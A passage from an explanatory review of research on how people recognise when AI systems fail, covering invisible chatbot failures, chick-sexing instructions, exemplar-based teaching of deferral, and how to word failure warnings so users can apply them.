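Among the failures that users didn't remark on, the most common type was what Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", in which the user stops before the problem is solved. Some of these users had probably noticed that something was wrong. In another common type, "the confidence trap", the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it, which is closer to missing the error. Users reacted openly especially often in software development, where they can often run the code and see that it doesn't work.

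When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. They report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still "invisible". But no user saw these new answers or could react to them, so this result is weak evidence of what people notice.

The study doesn't record what users knew about the AI's weaknesses. Suppose someone asks for the year a book came out, gets the wrong one and leaves. They may never have heard that chatbots make up facts. They may know it but think the question is too simple to go wrong, perhaps because a person who knew the book could easily answer it. Or they may have looked the year up afterwards and found the mistake. The conversation would be the same in each case, but only the second user knew about the weakness and failed to see that it applied to their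 question.

### Why incidents don't give a miss rate

Court cases and crash reports begin with an error that someone discovered, so they leave out people who recognised a risky case and dealt with it. A lawyer who looks up 20 citations and deletes two fakes does not appear in a database of sanctions. If the 239 US cases came from 1,000 briefs with invented citations, lawyers failed to catch the fakes in about a quarter of them, but if they came from 100,000, lawyers failed in only about 0.2%. Nobody knows how many such briefs there were, or how many fakes the courts have overlooked.

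The test-track study does include successes, since 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle. But drivers can steer around a rubbish bag without remembering a warning, so some of the 55 may have forgotten it and reacted as they would in any other car. The study therefore doesn't measure how often drivers recognised a known failure, although it does show that a recent, specific warning is not always enough to prevent a collision.

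## Which descriptions and training make a failure region easier to recognise?

Some rules are much easier to apply than others. Professionals take years to master telling male chicks from female ones, but a page of instructions brought beginners up to the professionals' level on a set of difficult pictures in about a minute.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks within hours of hatching, about a month before males and females look different from the outside. Professional sexers look at a chick's genital area for around half a second and classify more than 98% of chicks correctly. They told Biederman and Shiffrar (*Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, 1987) that they had needed two to six years to reach their best performance.

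The researchers gave 18 pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered. He circled a bump the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. The researchers noticed that the bead bulged in males and was flat or hollow in females, and Carlson agreed. None of the five other professionals they interviewed remembered seeing a diagram of this. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check their answers.

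Students and university staff with no experience sorted the 18 pictures, read an instruction sheet and sorted them again in a different order. The sheet explained how to find the bead by looking for two large lobes near the bottom of the picture. It compared the male bead to a ball or a watermelon, and the female bead to an upside-down pine tree or something flat. A second group sorted the pictures twice without the sheet.

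| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Beginners who didn't | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professionals | 72% | – |

The instructions also changed which pictures the beginners got wrong. Before they read the sheet, their accuracy on each picture correlated at only 0.21 with the professionals' accuracy. Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, which suggests that both groups were using the same feature.

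The professionals scored far below their usual level because the pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and because they couldn't squeeze the chick to make the bead easier to read, as they can with a live one. The researchers also worked out the rule from the same pictures used in the test, so it may fit those pictures unusually well. The beginners had only just read the rule and had to sort every picture, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have thought to use it unprompted.

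### Why the instructions worked

Biederman and Shiffrar argue that beginners struggle with complex objects because they don't know where to look or what to look for. The sheet gave them both pieces of information. It also relied on a difference in kind, since a bead either bulges or doesn't. People are quick to tell curved from straight, but slow and inaccurate at judging how curved or how long something is. A bulge is also recognisable from almost any angle.

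The rule needed only one feature. The researchers give a similar rule for seven tanks, in which a tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact if the back of its turret is completely rounded. They contrast it with rules that combine features, such as "six wheels on the ground and a curved hatch cover", which people find extremely hard to learn.

Most beginners who had no instructions seem to have assumed that a prominent bead meant a male. This is often true, but it misled them when a male had a small bead or a female had a large one. AI users may do something similar when they judge a question by how hard it looks.

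Few failure regions are likely to have such a convenient sign. Male and female chicks differ for a biological reason, but the cases an AI gets wrong may have no visible feature in common. If they do, the chick experiment suggests that telling people what the feature is and where to look for it can save them a lot of practice.

### Teaching with selected examples

Another way to teach a failure region is to show people examples and have them write the description themselves. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022), the study mentioned earlier, used this method, and only half of its participants got the regions right.

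A program chose the examples using a simple model of how people learn. In this model, a person compares each new case with the examples from the lessons. Each example has its own similarity cut-off, and if the new case is above it, the person applies that example's lesson, which is either to use the AI or not to. If several examples are similar enough, the person follows the majority, giving closer examples more weight. If none is, the person does whatever they would have done without the lessons. The program adds one example at a time, choosing the example and cut-off that would prevent the most errors. In the experiment, it accepted an example only if the same decision was best for every case within its cut-off.

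The program works less well if it doesn't know where the person is accurate. With 30 examples, simulated learners finished 6.4 percentage points below the best possible accuracy when the program had full information, and 13.5 points below when it didn't know their abilities. Without any lessons, they were 16.7 points below. The program didn't know the real participants' abilities.

The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The researchers had divided the passages into 11 topics, such as plants, politics and soccer, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty people went through nine lessons, each with these steps:

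1. They answered a question, or let the AI answer it.
2. They saw the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. They saw two more passages that marked the edge of the region. One was the least similar passage still inside it, and the other lay just outside, where the opposite decision was best. They also saw ten typical words from the region.
4. They wrote down what they had learned.

In one lesson, the AI was wrong on a question about two kinds of plant. It was also wrong on a passage about clementines but right on one about an underground water reserve in Nebraska. The typical words included "species" and "flowering". A participant might conclude that the AI was bad at questions about plants.

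Of the 50 participants, 25 wrote accurate lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about something other than the topic, such as whether the question repeated phrases from the passage. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant.

### Learning a region and recognising its members

Participants then answered 15 new questions without feedback. They could answer each one themselves or let the AI answer, but they couldn't see the AI's answer before choosing. The lessons they had written stayed on the screen, so they didn't have to remember them. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

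| | Accurate lessons | Other lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all questions | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Score on questions they answered themselves | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Score on questions they gave to the AI | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Share of questions they gave to the AI | 53.3% | 58.9% |

People who had learned the regions scored 9 points higher overall, but mainly because they did better on the questions they answered themselves. They may simply have been more careful readers.

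The third row is a better measure of recognition. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so someone who chose at random which questions to give it would score about 46.7 on the questions they gave it. Someone who recognised every topic would give it only questions it could answer and score 100. The people with accurate lessons scored 53.4, with a margin of error of 6.7 points, which is hardly distinguishable from choosing at random.

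Each person gave the AI about 8 questions, and it answered about 4.3 correctly. By a rough estimate, each person therefore gave it about 3.7 of the 8 questions it was bound to get wrong (47%) and kept about 2.7 of the 7 it would have got right (39%).

Not all of that 47% are misses. Pressing the button saved people from reading the passage. The researchers had also removed a sentence from each passage, which made some questions impossible to answer, so someone who recognised a weak topic but couldn't find the answer lost nothing by letting the AI guess. A few questions came from two topics that the lessons hadn't covered.

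Some of the lessons may also have been hard to apply, even though the researchers counted them as accurate. One participant wrote that the AI was better at politics and geography than at sports, but the researchers treated soccer and other sports as separate topics. If the AI was good at one and bad at the other, a participant who followed this lesson would underestimate the AI on the one it was good at.

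Half of the participants in the study didn't learn the regions, and many of those who did still gave the AI questions it couldn't answer. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that people can misapply a correct rule even while it is on the screen.

### A game with planted weaknesses

A more encouraging result comes from an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which people played a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II and could choose when to use an AI helper. The researchers had deliberately made the AI fail in certain situations. One version stopped attacking and merely walked towards the enemies whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines (soldiers). This version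 did badly in about a third of the rounds.

Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying explanations of its behaviour. An experimenter guided them through recordings of the AI's actions and the conditions that led to each one. Participants read each explanation aloud and said what they thought it meant. Afterwards, they scored higher and were better at choosing when to use the AI. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement before the explanations.

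Some players also learned to prevent the failure. They moved their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, so that the AI would keep fighting. The researchers often saw this after the explanations. It is good evidence that these players recognised the dangerous condition, because they had to notice that it was present or about to arise before they could prevent the failure.

Biederman and Shiffrar would expect the rule in this example to be hard to learn because it combines two features. But anyone can see where an enemy is and count soldiers. The players also had help from an experimenter and at least 50 hours' experience of the game.

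The paper doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement. Everyone received the explanations after already playing with the AI, so practice may have contributed. Clearer wording can't help the players who understood correct explanations and could have applied them, but didn't believe them because no human would fail in that way.

### Which method suits which cause

Nobody seems to have compared different ways of teaching the same failure region to AI users. Stringham and colleagues say they didn't compare teaching methods, and Anthis and colleagues only propose an experiment in which some participants would learn about a tool's error patterns. The table shows which problem each of five methods might reduce and how close anyone has come to testing it.

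| Method | Problem it might reduce | Tested with AI users? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that people can check | Unclear boundaries | Not separately |
| Pairs of near-identical cases on either side of the boundary | Unclear boundaries and misleading resemblance | Only looser contrasts, combined with other help |
| Practice at sorting cases, with feedback | The distance between a rule and a case | Yes, but without a description to apply |
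| Practice at saying that no rule applies | Descriptions stretched too far | No |
| If-then plans | Not thinking of the warning | No |

**Checkable wording.** Stringham and colleagues asked a language model to describe another model's errors and told it to avoid vague words such as "complex" and "ambiguous". One example they gave was "contains negation words in the question", which anyone can check by looking for words like "not". Another was "involves computing an integral as an intermediary step", which is precise but useful only to someone who can already see how to solve the problem.

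Asking for precise wording didn't always produce it. One description referred to "complex fraction arithmetic", which could mean difficult arithmetic with fractions or arithmetic with "complex fractions", the technical term for fractions that contain other fractions. The chick experiment is the best evidence that precise wording helps, but it didn't involve AI or compare precise instructions with vague ones.

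**Contrasting pairs.** Two pictures of the same dark highway, one empty and one with a single car, would show exactly where a warning about empty highways stops applying. They would also discourage people from relying on overall resemblance. The closest test is the exemplar study. Its comparison group saw 18 examples with important words highlighted, but no passages from either side of a boundary and no list of typical words. In that group, 14 of 50 people wrote accurate lessons, compared with 25 of 50 in the main group, a statistically significant difference. The contrasts may explain the difference, but so may the word list or the choice of examples. The passages were also far from identical, as the ones about the clementines and the water reserve show.

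Druce and colleagues report that starkly different examples of good and bad behaviour helped to correct players' mistaken beliefs, but they didn't test the examples separately. Contrast also improved the descriptions that IntegrAI wrote, though this concerns how software words a warning, not how people apply it. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest an album of rare chick types so that learners can compare similar ones side by side, but they didn't try it.

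Practice with feedback helped people predict whether an AI would correctly answer a question about an image, according to *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018). Each person saw 100 images with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" Some were told after each of the first 50 whether the AI had been right, and nobody received feedback on the last 50. On the last 50, people who had received feedback predicted correctly about 76% of the time, compared with about 63% for the others. Always predicting that the AI would be right would have scored 58%. Showing people the AI's confidence or the parts of the image it had used made no significant difference.

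The AI is long out of date, but the experiment shows that people can get noticeably better at predicting failures after 50 examples. The participants had no description to apply, so they may have been discovering a pattern rather than learning to recognise a known one.

When people practise with a description, it would be better to tell them whether each case fits it, not only whether the AI was right. An AI is often right inside a failure region, so learners can't tell from that alone whether they placed the case correctly. In the traffic-light lessons by Mozannar and colleagues, participants never had to decide whether an example belonged to a region. The program also chose only examples where the region's advice was correct, so participants had no practice with exceptions.

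Practice may help only with the kind of failure people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automatic aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced the aid missing faults, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced the misses later overlooked fewer problems when no alarm sounded, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis.

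The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more pessimistically, that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer's advice or to overlook what it misses. Bahner and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since training reduced one kind of error without eliminating it. But the review's conclusion is a reason not to expect much from a general lesson in being careful.

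**Learners could practise saying that no description applies.** The people taught by Stringham and colleagues often seemed to apply descriptions to questions that fitted none of them. Exercises could include many such questions, with separate answers for "none of these" and "I'm not sure". This should mostly reduce false alarms. The chick experiment could not test this approach, because every chick is either male or female.

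A user might decide in advance, "If a question asks me to convert units, I will do the sum before I look at the AI's answer." Psychologists call this kind of if-then plan an implementation intention, and have studied it as a way to help people remember to act at the right moment. It might help people like Gick and Holyoak's students, who knew a useful story but didn't think to use it. But the "if" part has to be easy to recognise. A plan that begins "If the question is complex" still leaves the user to judge whether the question is complex.

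### Rewriting "fails on complex images"

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 dashboard photographs for cyclists and gets 100 of them wrong. Its developer considers 300 of the photographs complex, and these include 70 of the errors. The warning "fails on complex images" then has a coverage of 70% (70 of the 100 errors) and an error ratio of 0.30 (70 errors ÷ 230 correct answers).

To improve it, the developer goes through the errors and asks what made each photograph seem complex. Many of the photographs have raindrops on the windscreen, so the new warning is "fails when you can see raindrops on the windscreen". Like the instructions for sexing chicks, it gives users one place to look and something that is either there or not. Users don't have to find the cyclist first. The warning fits 120 photographs, including 48 of the errors, so its error ratio is 0.67 (48 ÷ 72) but its coverage is only 48%. The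 other 22 errors that the old warning covered were in photographs that seemed complex for other reasons.

The loss is smaller in practice, because users can't apply the old warning reliably. Suppose they recognise 60% of the photographs the developer calls complex and wrongly include 20% of the rest, but recognise 95% of the photographs with raindrops and wrongly include only 1% of the rest. If the users' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's errors, and two users make them independently, the results are roughly as follows.

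| | "Complex images" | "Raindrops on the windscreen" |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage if applied perfectly | 70% | 48% |
| Photographs a user suspects | 320 | 123 |
| AI errors among them | 48 | 46 |
| Photographs that two users classify alike | 63% | 97% |

The user finds almost as many errors with the new warning and has less than half as many photographs to check. This advantage depends on the assumed rates. If the user could recognise 90% of the complex photographs, they would find many more errors with the old warning than with the new one, but would still have far more photographs to check.

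A second warning could recover some of the lost coverage. If 40 of the photographs without raindrops were taken after dark, and the AI got 16 of those wrong, adding "or when it is dark" would raise coverage to 64%. Users would then have to remember two conditions and decide whether dusk counts as dark. If software detected raindrops or darkness and showed a warning on each affected photograph, users would not have to make that judgement.
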